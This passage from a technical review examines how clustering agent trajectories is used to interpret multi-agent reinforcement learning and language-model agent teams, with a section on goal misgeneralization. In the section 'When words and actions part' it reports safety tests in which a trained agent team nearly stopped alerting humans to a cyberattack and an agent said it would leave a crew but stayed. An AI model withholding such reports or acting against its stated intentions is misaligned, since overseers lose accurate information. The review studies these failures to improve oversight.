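| Position −0.35, moving right at 0.028 | Accelerate left for one step | 17 | 22 |
| Position −0.7, at rest | Accelerate right for three steps | 37 | 41 |

Under the stated reward, the first trip falls from 84 steps to 79 and the second from 64 to 60, a reduction of about 6% each. These improvements cover only two starting states. The researchers did not retrain the policy or report whether the same changes help in the rest of each cluster.

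The researchers acknowledge that someone who knew the task could have found the faults without clustering. A simple search would show how much the clusters add. For each of the 100 starting states, the researchers could force the first action fully left or fully right and record any gain. The clusters would be useful for finding faults if the gains were concentrated in the two suspicious ones. If gains were just as common elsewhere, the researchers may only have looked closely at two episodes that had room for improvement.

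Changing one agent's action also changes what its teammates see and do. If an autoscaling agent adds replicas earlier, the resource manager may remove some from another service, and this repair could make the team perform worse. Testing each repair therefore requires replaying several episodes with the whole team and measuring the team's return.

### Matching an animation to a summary

In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can use a shortened trajectory. Their software groups similar game frames that occur close together in time and keeps one typical image per group. It shows these images in time order on a slider and also as a map with connected points.

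Nine people with computer science backgrounds but no expertise in reinforcement learning took part. In each question, they watched an animation of an agent playing an Atari game and had to pick the matching trajectory from six, each from a different agent. After a tutorial, they answered one question for each of five games with the shortened trajectories and one with six full animations. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

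The researchers plot accuracy for each game and describe the two displays as comparable, with no statistically significant difference in any game. They take this as a sign that the summaries preserve the important information, but the sample is far too small to support that conclusion. Each display received only nine answers per game, and even nine correct answers with one display and five with the other would not have been a significant difference under their test (p ≈ 0.08).

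The task also doesn't require much understanding of the agent. One participant described skimming the images and comparing them with the animation. This is a sensible way to find a match, but a participant would learn little from it about what the agent would do next. Saving time may be the main advantage of a summary, but participants had unlimited time, and the published results do not compare how long they took with each display. Most participants found the tool useful, especially the slider. They disagreed about the map, which some found cluttered or hard to follow.

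Other user studies leave similar doubts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed 20 people four trajectories, two of which came from the cluster that supposedly explained an agent's action. About 72.5% of the answers picked one of those two, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers considered the sample too small to support the original claim. In Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, 15 people watched clips grouped by cluster and rated whether each group showed a consistent skill. The average ratings ranged from 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5. The reported results include no ratings of clips grouped at random, which people might also have found fairly consistent.

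For teams, the questions should be about relations between agents, such as which agent would take over if another stopped. A reader with four sliders could recognise every agent and still be unable to answer such questions. The question-based studies by Boggess and colleagues are a better model here.

### Testing stability by resampling

An analyst can check many of the choices behind a clustering without true labels or volunteers. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes the general procedure:

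1. Make many altered copies of the data, for example by leaving out a random fifth of the episodes each time.
2. Cluster every copy in the same way.
3. For each pair of results, match the cluster names as well as possible, then count the share of shared trajectories on which the results still disagree.
4. Average these shares to get the instability.

If two clusterings of ten trajectories differ on two of them after their clusters are matched, their disagreement is 0.2. The alterations must be large enough to matter but small enough to preserve real groups, and von Luxburg acknowledges that this balance is hard to quantify.

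With a team of agents, the analyst should leave out whole episodes, because agents in the same episode influence one another. If the data come from many training runs, leaving out whole runs is better, because episodes from the same run can be nearly identical.

To test the number of clusters, the analyst repeats the procedure for each candidate number. If the data have two well-separated groups and k-means is set to find three, it splits one group in about half the runs and the other group in the rest, so the instability is high. But even in data with no groups, instability tends to rise with the number of clusters. Analysts usually correct for this by shuffling each feature separately across trajectories, which destroys any groups, and comparing the instability of the real data with that of the shuffled data.

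Wu and colleagues offer another way to choose where to cut a tree. Their algorithm draws each merge at random, with closer pairs more likely, and uses the known probabilities to calculate a valid p-value. The analyst stops at the first merge with strong evidence against it. In 100 runs on 30 points from two groups, two clusters was clearly the most common result. But the calculation assumes each item is a list of numbers with bell-shaped noise. Action sequences compared by DTW don't fit this assumption, so resampling is the safer choice for a tree like KARMA's.

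To test the distance measure, an analyst needs to cluster each altered copy twice, for instance with DTW and with the step-by-step distance. If the two clusterings of one copy differ much more than clusterings of different copies under the same distance, the clusters depend on the measure. The same comparison works for features. An analyst could remove the service numbers from KARMA's actions, or cut all trajectories to the same length, and check whether the same groups still appear.

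A test of sensitivity to the random seed should keep the data fixed and change only the seed. Von Luxburg distinguishes small shifts at the edges of clusters from jumps to a different solution, and suspects that jumps matter more. PG-Kmeans clearly jumps, since on HalfCheetah about half of its single runs were almost perfect and the rest were much worse. Zhang and colleagues found that t-SNE maps of a game-playing agent changed with the seed, while their own projection did not. But their projection is a trained network that always gives the same output for the same input, so a new seed at the drawing stage could not have changed it. A better test would retrain the network with a new seed.

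Projection settings need the most care when the projection comes before the clustering, as in Mountain Car, because they then affect the groups as well as the picture. Varying the seed is not enough to reveal false patterns. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, 1,000 UMAP projections of pure noise gave almost the same picture, including dense and sparse areas that did not exist in the data. Adding 1% or 5% noise to the data before projecting reduced these false patterns without much loss of quality. Small changes to the data are a useful test for t-SNE too, as Bergam and colleagues produced very different maps from sets of 200 points whose squared distances matched to within about 1%.

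Even a very stable clustering can be wrong. Suppose a team's trajectories form three groups: agents that scale up early, scale up late, or trim. If the analyst asks for two clusters, the first two groups may merge in every copy of the data. The result will then look reliable but hide a difference that matters in a surge. The agents under KARMA's hard roles would probably also form the same clusters every time, because the rules that separate them don't depend on which episodes the analyst leaves out.

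## Clustering the runs of language-model agents

Every check described so far needs a way to compare two steps. This was fairly easy for KARMA's agents, since each action was a number of replicas to add or remove. A language-model agent acts by writing text and calling tools, such as a search engine or a file editor, and shared wording is a poor guide to whether two messages mean the same thing. An agent can commit to the same job by writing "I'll take the parser" or "leave parsing to me", which have hardly any words in common, while "the parser works" and "the parser never works" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

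Researchers have two main ways to group the runs of language-model agents. They can embed each step with a text encoder, which turns similar passages into nearby vectors, or they can have another language model sort the runs into categories. Embeddings work with the usual clustering algorithms, but it is hard to tell why two steps are close. The language model's categories have readable names, but a fixed list of them will miss any kind of behaviour that nobody thought to include.

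The runs are also long. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) puts them at 10 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A run of 500,000 tokens over 100 turns averages 5,000 tokens per turn, which is a lot to reduce to one vector or label.

Language-model agents in a team often work at their own pace and read a message only when they finish their current turn. To build a joint trajectory, an analyst therefore has to align their actions by clock time or by which message led to which action.

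### Prompted teams and trained teams

In a prompted team, a developer assigns roles to several copies of an existing model without changing its weights. Early systems such as MetaGPT and ChatDev simulated a software company this way. If clustering recovers the roles of such a team, the clusters may only reflect that the agents followed their prompts, much as KARMA's clusters may only reflect its hard constraints.

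A prompted team can also organise itself. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5 could coordinate only through messaging tools. About a dozen became sub-leads for the rest when the task was to formalise mathematics, but the team stayed flat on a knowledge-base task. This structure formed within a single run, without any change to the model.

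Joint training changes the model, so a team's habits can develop over thousands of runs. Only joint training is multi-agent reinforcement learning in the full sense. Kimi K2.5 is an intermediate case, because its developers trained the agent that assigns the work and froze the agents that do it. Much of the research on clustering language-model runs concerns single agents, which have no division of labour to find.

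### How Avalon-M1's teams plan their work

Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters, is the case closest to the teams in earlier sections. In each run, one copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. Training adds up all the agents' rewards and gives every token they wrote the same credit, regardless of what each agent contributed.

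All the agents run on the same weights, so a specialist differs from the others only in its instructions, its tools and what it has seen so far. Hu and colleagues' method of clustering trajectories by policy would therefore find only one policy here, and any roles must come from the context.

Zarov and colleagues studied how the teams' organisation changed over 200 training steps, using 7,906 runs from 15 environments in which a team builds software from scratch. A judge model read each team's plan, hires, messages and first file writes, then classified its opening plan. The categories included component-based plans, in which different specialists build different parts of the program, and build, test and review pipelines, in which one agent owns the code and the others check it. Human auditors agreed with the judge 95% of the time.

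| Runs | Component-based plans | Build, test and review pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| 15 training environments | 71% → 36% | 22% → 49% |
| Three held-out benchmarks | 62% → 17% | up 21 points |

These categories come from a judge, not from clustering the plans. If each plan has exactly one label, the share that fits neither category grew from 7% to 15% in the training environments. On the held-out benchmarks, it grew by 24 percentage points, since component-based plans fell by 45 points and pipelines rose by only 21. Clustering the plans that fit neither category would be an easy way to find out what the two categories miss.

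Judge error is unlikely to explain the main change. Even if the judge had overcounted component-based plans by five percentage points early in training and undercounted them by five at the end, their true share would still have fallen from 66% to 41%.

The training set-up is a more serious alternative explanation. The time limit rose from two hours to just over five, and a pipeline needs time because testers must wait for something to test. The held-out runs help address this concern because they had a fixed limit of 12 hours. A penalty for leaving posts unfilled may also have encouraged pipelines, because testing and review are obvious jobs for a specialist who has no separate part to build. The researchers acknowledge that they imposed the chief executive role, and that the model may have picked up human ideas about organisation before this training.

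The new plans did not clearly make teams better than single agents. On the three held-out benchmarks, the final model's eight-specialist teams scored 31.2% against 30.6% for a single agent on ProgramBench, 41.6% against 48.3% on Terminal-Bench, and 0.181 against 0.185 on EdgeBench. Teams of two or four did slightly better than the single agent on EdgeBench. A plan can become more common during training without causing scores to improve, and Zarov and colleagues do not settle whether the new plans caused the improvement.

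The logs contain better evidence of a role. The software records every message and every time one agent reads another's log, whereas Soulé and colleagues had to infer communication partly from timing for KARMA's graph. The share of hires with titles such as "Lead Engineer" rose from about 1% to 11% in the 15 environments. In teams of at least three specialists, the others read the lead's log 15 times as often as a peer's and sent the lead 3.3 times as many messages. The lead was the most-contacted agent in 78% of teams. An analyst could map the team directly from these counts, which rely on job titles to identify the lead but need no embedding or judge.

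### Turning runs into paths

Gill and colleagues do use clustering, on single agents. They recorded three models on benchmarks for customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, with 50 runs per model of each task. They kept only the tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. One of their methods turns each run into a path through a graph:

1. A text encoder embeds each action and the environment's response to it, and the two vectors are joined end to end.
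2. The HDBSCAN algorithm clusters the steps from all runs of one task. It finds dense groups, sets their number itself, and leaves scattered steps unassigned. The researchers put these leftovers in one extra group.
3. Each group becomes a numbered state, and each run becomes a list of states, such as 4, 4, 7, 2.
4. A simple classifier learns to predict from the list whether the run succeeded.

The researchers compared these paths with a much simpler representation, the average of all the step vectors in a run. They also trained a neural network, Precog-RM, to place runs of the same task close together if they end the same way. The table below reports AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For the first two methods, the table shows the best of the classifiers tried.

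| Benchmark | Model | Average of steps | Path through clusters | Precog-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.928 | 0.868 | 0.950 |
| | Qwen3-80B | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| Function calling | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.830 | 0.857 | 0.876 |
| | Qwen3-80B | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 0.927 | 0.948 | 0.873 |
| Medical diagnosis | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.773 | 0.688 | 0.777 |
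| | Qwen3-80B | 0.849 | 0.792 | 0.865 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.781 |

The clusters keep a lot of information about success, but they beat the plain average in only four of the nine cases. Precog-RM scored highest in seven. The main advantage of the clusters, which these scores don't measure, is that a person can open state 7 and read the steps in it. The scores also don't measure whether those steps would make sense together, because a cluster can predict failure even if its steps look unrelated.

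Including the order of the states did little to improve classification. In six of the nine cases, a classifier that only counted how often a run visited each state did at least as well as those that used sequences, and the classifiers that used sequences of up to five states were never the best. Order may matter more than this suggests, because each classifier had only about 33 runs to learn from, and most long sequences would be too rare to be useful.

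All the methods did worst on medical diagnosis, and the researchers found a likely reason. When they took away the agents' ability to order tests, 62% to 83% of scenarios, depending on the model, showed no clear drop in success. In those scenarios, the model could often reach the diagnosis from its own knowledge, so the recorded questions and answers had little to do with the result. Clustering an agent's actions cannot find the decisive step if that step happens inside the model. The researchers scored only the scenarios that did depend on tests, and the results were still low.

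### Five answers to one question

Clustering can also group the answers an agent gives when it repeats a task. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find and repair ambiguous instructions. In its worked example, a small team of prompted agents controls access to a protected resource. An orchestrator can call two sub-agents, one to check whether a user is authorised and one to check whether the user is trusted. The orchestrator's instructions are "Users are generally allowed. Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted." This could mean rejecting users who fail both checks or users who fail either one.

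The researchers asked 100 times whether Trudy, who is authorised but untrusted, may have access, and got 98 valid runs. Process mining, which reconstructs a workflow from event logs, then produced a graph with three nodes, in which the orchestrator calls a checker and then takes over again to decide.

Next, they embedded the final answers and applied k-means, which gave five clusters. A language model read three samples to name each cluster. The largest, with 58 runs, was "Allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted". The second, with 37, was "Apology and refusal". The other three had one run each.

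The two large clusters reveal the ambiguity, but the first is named after a rule and the second mostly after a tone. "Sorry, Trudy can't have access" and "Sorry, I can't help with that" would both fit the second name, although only the first sentence is a decision about Trudy. The pipeline strips formatting and reduces each text to a short sentence only after clustering, so this step can't keep politeness from influencing the clusters.

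A person then picks the desirable cluster, and that choice labels every run in it. A mistake here would mislabel almost all the runs. David and colleagues expect Trudy to be rejected, yet they write that the user chose "cluster 1", and the first cluster in their list is the one that allows access, though they may be counting from zero.

To explain the clusters, a language model lists features of the texts, and a decision tree ranks the features by how well they separate the clusters. The top two features were the form of the refusal and the condition stated in the answer, which nearly restate the difference between the answers. Comparing the 58 runs with the 37 on the workflow graph would be more informative, because it could show whether the orchestrator had called different checkers.

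The pipeline then writes corrections into the orchestrator's instructions, including one to refuse if either condition holds. Accuracy rose from 50% to 87%. The 50% doesn't match either cluster (37 of 98 is 38%, and 58 of 98 is 59%), so it probably comes from separate runs.

David and colleagues also tested the method on four benchmarks, where it raised accuracy on GAIA's research tasks from 70.0% to 75.2% at the smallest budget. But they used the benchmarks' own pass-or-fail labels instead of clustering the answers, so these results are not evidence that the clustering works.

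They are not strong evidence for the explanations either. The original design discards any decision tree that predicts success poorly. When the researchers kept all the trees, scores were 5.9 points higher on average. Advice based on the poor predictors evidently still helped, so a better prompt doesn't prove that the diagnosis behind it was right. Some of the named faults were also more common in successful runs. On one benchmark, an agent repeated an earlier agent's work in 80% of failed runs and 92% of successful ones. The researchers say they have not tested whether a different sample of runs would produce the same features.

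### A tree of choices within one run

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree that looks a little like a dendrogram but shows one long run of a research agent instead of comparing many runs. The research goal is at the root, each turn is a node, and branches show the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. Clicking a node shows what the agent did and which papers, hypotheses or experiments resulted.

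In the main study, 14 researchers each reviewed two runs on questions from their own work. They used Atlas for one and a standard chat window with a file viewer for the other, and the order varied. The runs averaged 84 minutes, with 22 deferred and six ruled-out options. On a seven-point scale, the median score for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without.

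The chat transcript also contained the rejected directions, so the improvement probably came mostly from the layout. However, the runs that people reviewed in the standard interface contained about 26% more items on average (190 against 151), which could account for some of the extra workload. The study measured only what participants thought of the tools, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether people checked the agent's work more accurately.

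The branches come from notes that the agent writes as it works. The agent is told to include a decision section and, in some phases, to list two or three deferred options each time unless only one path is plausible. The tree records how the agent described its choices, so an alternative it made up to fill the list would look the same as one it had seriously considered.

The tree can still expose mistakes. In a week-long trial with six of the participants, one person concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended data set. Another participant distrusted Atlas's separate view of clustered documents because the basis for the grouping was unclear. Suh and colleagues tested mostly single agents, and they point out that in a team, a decision may emerge from exchanges between several agents and not correspond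 to any single node.

### Clusters that follow the topic or the wording

Text embeddings capture what a passage is about, and two teams that organise themselves in the same way may be working on very different things. Suppose an embedding has four numbers, which stand for chess, file compression, component-based work and pipeline work, and that the subject counts three times as much as the organisation:

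- Chess engine, component-based: (3, 0, 1, 0)
- Chess engine, pipeline: (3, 0, 0, 1)
- Compression tool, component-based: (0, 3, 1, 0)

The two chess teams are 1.4 apart, while the two component-based teams are 4.2 apart. An ordinary clustering algorithm would therefore group these runs by subject rather than strategy.

One remedy is to subtract the average vector of all runs on the same task. If both kinds of plan are equally common in each task, the vectors for the two component-based teams both become (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5). But if every compression team uses a component-based plan, the subtraction removes the strategy from their vectors along with the subject. Real embeddings don't separate subject and strategy this neatly, but the same risk applies.

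Gill and colleagues avoid the problem by clustering each task separately, but the tasks then have no states in common. Their results with Precog-RM suggest that the problem is hard to escape. Precog-RM worked on new tasks from the benchmarks it was trained on, but did no better than an untrained network on unfamiliar benchmarks.

For one model on the customer-service tasks, Gill and colleagues found that adding the agent's written reasoning to the steps before clustering lowered the score from 0.916 to 0.852. Clustering the reasoning alone gave 0.790, but averaging the reasoning vectors without clustering them gave 0.886. The reasoning evidently contains information about success that the clusters lose, perhaps because the same idea can be worded in many ways.

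Training can also change an agent's writing style. Avalon-M1-Mini's reasoning, for example, became more clipped as training went on. If an analyst embedded that reasoning and early and late runs formed separate clusters, the difference might be stylistic. The analyst could test this by having another model rewrite all the texts in a uniform style and then clustering them again. Clusters that disappeared probably reflected wording, although the rewriting could also remove real differences.

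### When words and actions part

An accurate reading of what agents write can still give a false picture of what they do. In one of Avalon-M1's safety tests, other agents press the team to join a cyberattack. The team never took part, but it almost stopped telling humans about the attack as training went on. An agent reported it in 77% of runs at training step 50 and in at most 3% from step 150 onwards. Between steps 50 and 180, at least one agent's reasoning considered alerting humans in 97% to 100% of runs. An analyst who clustered the runs by their reasoning would probably group the early and late ones together and miss the drop in reporting, which a count of the reports shows.

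In another test, a crew running out of air drew lots to decide who should leave. One agent was drawn on the first day and wrote that it was happy to go if the group thought it should, but it was still aboard when the air ran out. A judge that read only the opening messages could easily have labelled the agent a volunteer.

The judge labelled the opening plans of Avalon-M1's software teams using each plan and the team's first file writes. The file writes tie the label to some early action, but a team can abandon its plan later in a run that lasts hours. The human audit tested whether the judge had classified the plans correctly, but people who read the same opening material would also miss any later changes.

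Zarov and colleagues report that lead engineers made twice as many production tool calls (calls that do the building work) as other specialists. At that ratio, the lead in a team of eight specialists would make only two-ninths of those calls, or 22%, which fits poorly with a plan in which one agent writes the code. The comparison is rough, because not every team with a lead had a pipeline plan, and one call may write a single line or a whole file.

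The researchers could check the judge's labels against the logs by calculating the share of each run's final code that came from its main author. If one agent wrote most of the code in the pipeline runs but not in the component-based ones, the labels would describe how the teams worked, not just how they planned to work.

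## What trajectories show about goals and changing conditions

Checking a label against the logs can establish what a team did in its recorded runs. But Soulé and colleagues describe KARMA's analysis as ensuring alignment with goals and resilience to dynamic workloads. Both claims are partly about what the agents would do in unrecorded situations, which is much harder to establish.

### What "aligned with its goal" can mean

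An agent may match its assigned role, may help the team achieve what the owner wants, and may pursue a goal that would still guide it in a different environment.

KARMA's alignment score measures only how well agents match their assigned roles, and its resilience measurements cover only the owner's objective. Neither shows whether an agent would keep its goal under other conditions. Finding out requires changing the environment and observing what the agent does.

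### Two goals, one recording

Suppose two agents manage a chain of two services. Each request to the front service creates a request at the back service. Agent 1 scales the front service and agent 2 scales the back. Agent 2 can see its own queue and agent 1's replica count, and it could have learned either to keep the back queue short or to copy agent 1's last change.

| Situation | Agent 1 | Agent 2, keeping its queue short | Agent 2, copying agent 1 |
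|---|---|---|---|
| Steady traffic (recorded) | no change | no change | no change |
| Surge at the front (recorded) | adds 2 | adds 2 a step later | adds 2 a step later |
| Batch job sends requests straight to the back (new) | no change | adds 2 | no change |
| Surge of requests that the front can answer alone (new) | adds 2 | no change | adds 2 a step later |

In the recorded situations, agent 2 sees and does the same things under both rules, so the distance between the two versions is 0 under any measure. Clustering joint trajectories doesn't help because those are identical too. An analyst would probably label the cluster "relieves bottlenecks". If agent 2 is copying, that label is wrong, and the back service will be overloaded the first time someone runs a batch job.

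More recordings of the same situations would not help. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two goals after seeing a trajectory τ are

P(goal 1 | τ) / P(goal 2 | τ) = [P(τ | goal 1) / P(τ | goal 2)] × [P(goal 1) / P(goal 2)]

Both rules make the recorded trajectories equally probable, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the analyst's odds stay the same, however many episodes are recorded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of this kind to infer which goal an agent appears to pursue.

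*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a real agent with the same ambiguity. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. Its training partner always visited them in the right order, so following the partner and finding the right order led to the same path. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent still moved skilfully around the obstacles, but it kept following the partner and was repeatedly penalised, although it could observe the penalties. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of ability rather than a different goal.

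### One behaviour, many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that behaviour often fits many reward functions, even with unlimited data. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They point out that this ambiguity is harmless if all the candidate rewards lead to the same outcome in the intended use.

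Ambiguity about an agent's rewards can become harmful when the environment changes. One form of ambiguity arises when rewards depend on what happens after an action, because only the average over the possible results affects which policy is best. Suppose that adding a replica works 90% of the time and causes a crash 10% of the time. One agent earns 1 point either way. Another earns 1.11 points if the replica works and nothing if there is a crash, which also averages about 1. If doing nothing earns 0.8 and later consequences don't matter, both agents add the replica, and their recordings match. If the crash rate then rises to 50%, the first agent still expects 1 point and carries on, while the second stops because it expects only 0.56, less than it would earn by doing nothing.

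Trajectories leave more ambiguity about goals when there are several agents. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the stag hunt, a game in which two players each hunt stag or hare. In the usual version, a player whose partner hunts hare should do the same. If both players always hunt stag, an observer learns only that neither would gain by switching alone. Their behaviour also fits a game where stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, and one where the players could equally well settle into one hunting stag and the other hare. A recording of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of what either agent would do if the other stopped cooperating.

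Freihaut and Ramponi's remedy is to assume that the players choose with some randomness, in a way that leaves the game with a single equilibrium. The assumption helps with the theory, but an analyst would have to check that the trained agents choose that way.

### Agents that kept the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agents might have learned to move right or to look for the wall beside the coin. Further experiments favoured the first explanation.

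*CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly above a baseline of 55.5%. The agent was mostly running into coins on its way right rather than seeking them. KARMA's procedure for finding missions could easily list the coin as a goal here, because every run that counts as a success reaches it.

The more recent *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measures how common the revealing situations must be in training. In one task, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. With standard training, the mouse learned to seek the corner rather than the cheese unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10% revealing situations, and a third task needed about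 1%. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had seen a large improvement when 2% of training levels were revealing.

If returns run from 0 to 1 and one maze in 1,000 distinguishes the two goals, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.001 in average return. Training could easily stop before correcting such a small loss. This rarity is also a problem for clustering recordings, because a sample of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none that distinguish the goals.

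Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested 108 agents. They trained each one to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on another object. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent more often reached first in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Guessing would be right about half the time, so these agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations they had never met.

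Those preferences depended on the agents' whole training history. Agents still valued features of their first object after training on the second. For example, two agents might both have been trained most recently to reach a red cross, but only one had earlier learned to reach a blue diamond. In mazes with only a red cross, both should go straight to it, so clustering those recordings would probably group the two agents together, while recordings from mazes with two objects could separate them.

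An analyst may therefore learn things about an agent's goals from its training records that its trajectories don't show. Brown and Young built a model that predicts preferences from the sequence of training tasks. It used 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, and a version fitted only to agents with one training stage also worked for agents with two. General rules about which features agents prefer are less reliable. Brown and Young's agents were guided more by shape than by colour, but Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, and it preferred a yellow gem to a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

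### Narrowing the possibilities

Analysts arguably don't need to identify the exact reward. They only need to vary the conditions until the goals that matter would lead to different behaviour, and in the two-service example adding a single batch job is enough. Theory also supports this approach. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced ambiguity about the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves for one class of problems that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward but different discount rates (the weight they give to later rewards) determines that reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that both agents act optimally and share a reward, which are strong assumptions about a trained team.

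Varied training can also improve the goal an agent learns. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, agents collect apples and pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, and in longer episodes they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps. An analyst who recorded only the first 25 steps would have had little chance of seeing the difference between the agents.

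Testing an agent in a new condition rules out only the goals that would have produced different behaviour there. If agent 2 passes the batch-job test, it isn't simply copying agent 1, but it could still be responding to processor load rather than to its queue. The analyst should therefore list the rival goals first, then look for conditions in which they would lead to different behaviour.

An analyst can also change what the agent believes instead of changing the environment. Grupen could distinguish policies that coordinated from policies that acted independently by overwriting agents' estimates of their teammates. Altering an agent's estimates about itself showed how lazy it was. The analyst could test agent 2 in a similar way, without a specially built policy, by feeding it a false replica count for agent 1 and checking whether agent 2 copied the false change.

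### What TREX adds

Many systems have several objectives that conflict. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, use clustering to find out which behaviours serve which objective. They study single simulated robots with two objectives and a user who sets the weight of each. For one setting of the weights, the method works as follows:

1. Record the trained agent and cut the recordings into overlapping segments of 20 steps.
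2. Turn each segment into an embedding and cluster the embeddings with k-means.
3. Train one policy to imitate all the segments, and one more for each cluster with that cluster left out.
4. Compare the policies' returns on each objective.

For the HalfCheetah runner, the objectives are speed and energy saving. With equal weights, the returns were:

| Imitation policy | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
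| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Leaving out cluster 0 raised the speed return by 34% and cut energy saving by 15%. This fits the video frames, where the robot in cluster 0 takes small, slow hops. (The paper's discussion section states the result the wrong way round.) The comparison shows an analyst what a behaviour contributes, which a label such as "small hops" doesn't. The same test would suit KARMA, whose reward combines five measurements. It could check whether leaving out the segments where agents scale early makes the imitators worse on latency but no worse on anything else.

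TREX can only divide behaviour among objectives that someone has already listed. If agent 2 copies agent 1, the analysis might well show that this keeps the queue short. That would be true for the recorded traffic, but it would hide the problem that copying may not work when traffic changes.

The returns also come from imitators rather than the original agent. With equal weights, the HalfCheetah imitator trained on all segments earned 10% less for speed than the agent it imitated. For a simulated swimmer, the gap on the first objective was 23%, as large as many of the effects that Rajapakse and colleagues attribute to clusters. They report no control that leaves out an equal number of randomly chosen segments, which would show how much the returns change from having less data alone.

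A cluster's summary score is the difference between the weighted changes in the two objectives, but the HalfCheetah figures omit the weights. The printed score for cluster 0 is 0.488. With the weights, it would be 0.244, which is lower than the 0.363 for one of the swimmer's clusters.

### The delay that DTW removes

A cluster view covers only the loads in the recordings, and a distance measure can discard a feature that matters under other loads. In the four-sequence example, A = (0, 0, 2, 2) and B = (0, 2, 2, 2) have a DTW distance of 0, although A starts scaling up one step later than B.

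Suppose both services start with two replicas, each replica handles ten requests per step, and new replicas work at once. If traffic over the four steps is 20, 20, 40 and 40 requests, neither service ever has a queue. In a surge to 60, they fare very differently:

| Step | Requests | Replicas, B | Waiting, B | Replicas, A | Waiting, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
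| 3 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 60 |

A always has the number of replicas that B had one step earlier. If the service crashes when more than 50 requests are waiting, A crashes but B doesn't.

Several changes to the distance would make the delay count:

| Distance | A to B |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DTW | 0 |
| DTW that pairs steps at most one apart | 0 |
| DTW with a charge of 0.5 for each step of time difference in a pair | 1 |
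| Step by step, on changes in replicas | 2 |
| Step by step, on total replicas added so far | 6 |

Limiting how far DTW can stretch the sequences is a common precaution, but delays within the limit still add nothing to the distance. A penalty for time differences is more flexible. Here, with a penalty of 0.5 per step, the optimal path includes two pairs that are one step apart, so the distance is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the penalty is above 1 per step, the straight pairing gives a smaller total and the distance stays at 2.

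The step-by-step distances also have a drawback, because they compare behaviour at the same time step even when events happen at different times. If a surge arrives at step 10 in one episode and step 15 in another, an agent that responds immediately both times will seem to behave differently. Soulé and colleagues sensibly chose DTW to allow for variations in timing across test episodes. The analyst can allow for these variations and still detect slow responses by aligning the recordings at the start of the surge, then using a distance that penalises delay.

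Even then, A and B may share a cluster. They are 2 apart under the step-by-step distance on changes and at least 5 from C and D, so a cut into two groups keeps A and B together. The safest solution is to record the response time as a separate number and show its spread for every cluster.

### A test with new surges

The workload claim can be tested directly. The following protocol would suit a system like KARMA:

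1. Train at least ten teams from different random seeds.
2. For each team, record episodes under ordinary load, cluster the action sequences, and fix every setting.
3. Record more ordinary episodes, and set the clusters' boundaries so that 95% of these episodes fall inside.
4. Define failure in advance, for example as losing more than 5% of requests.
5. Replay surges that were absent from both training and clustering, with the same surges for every team.
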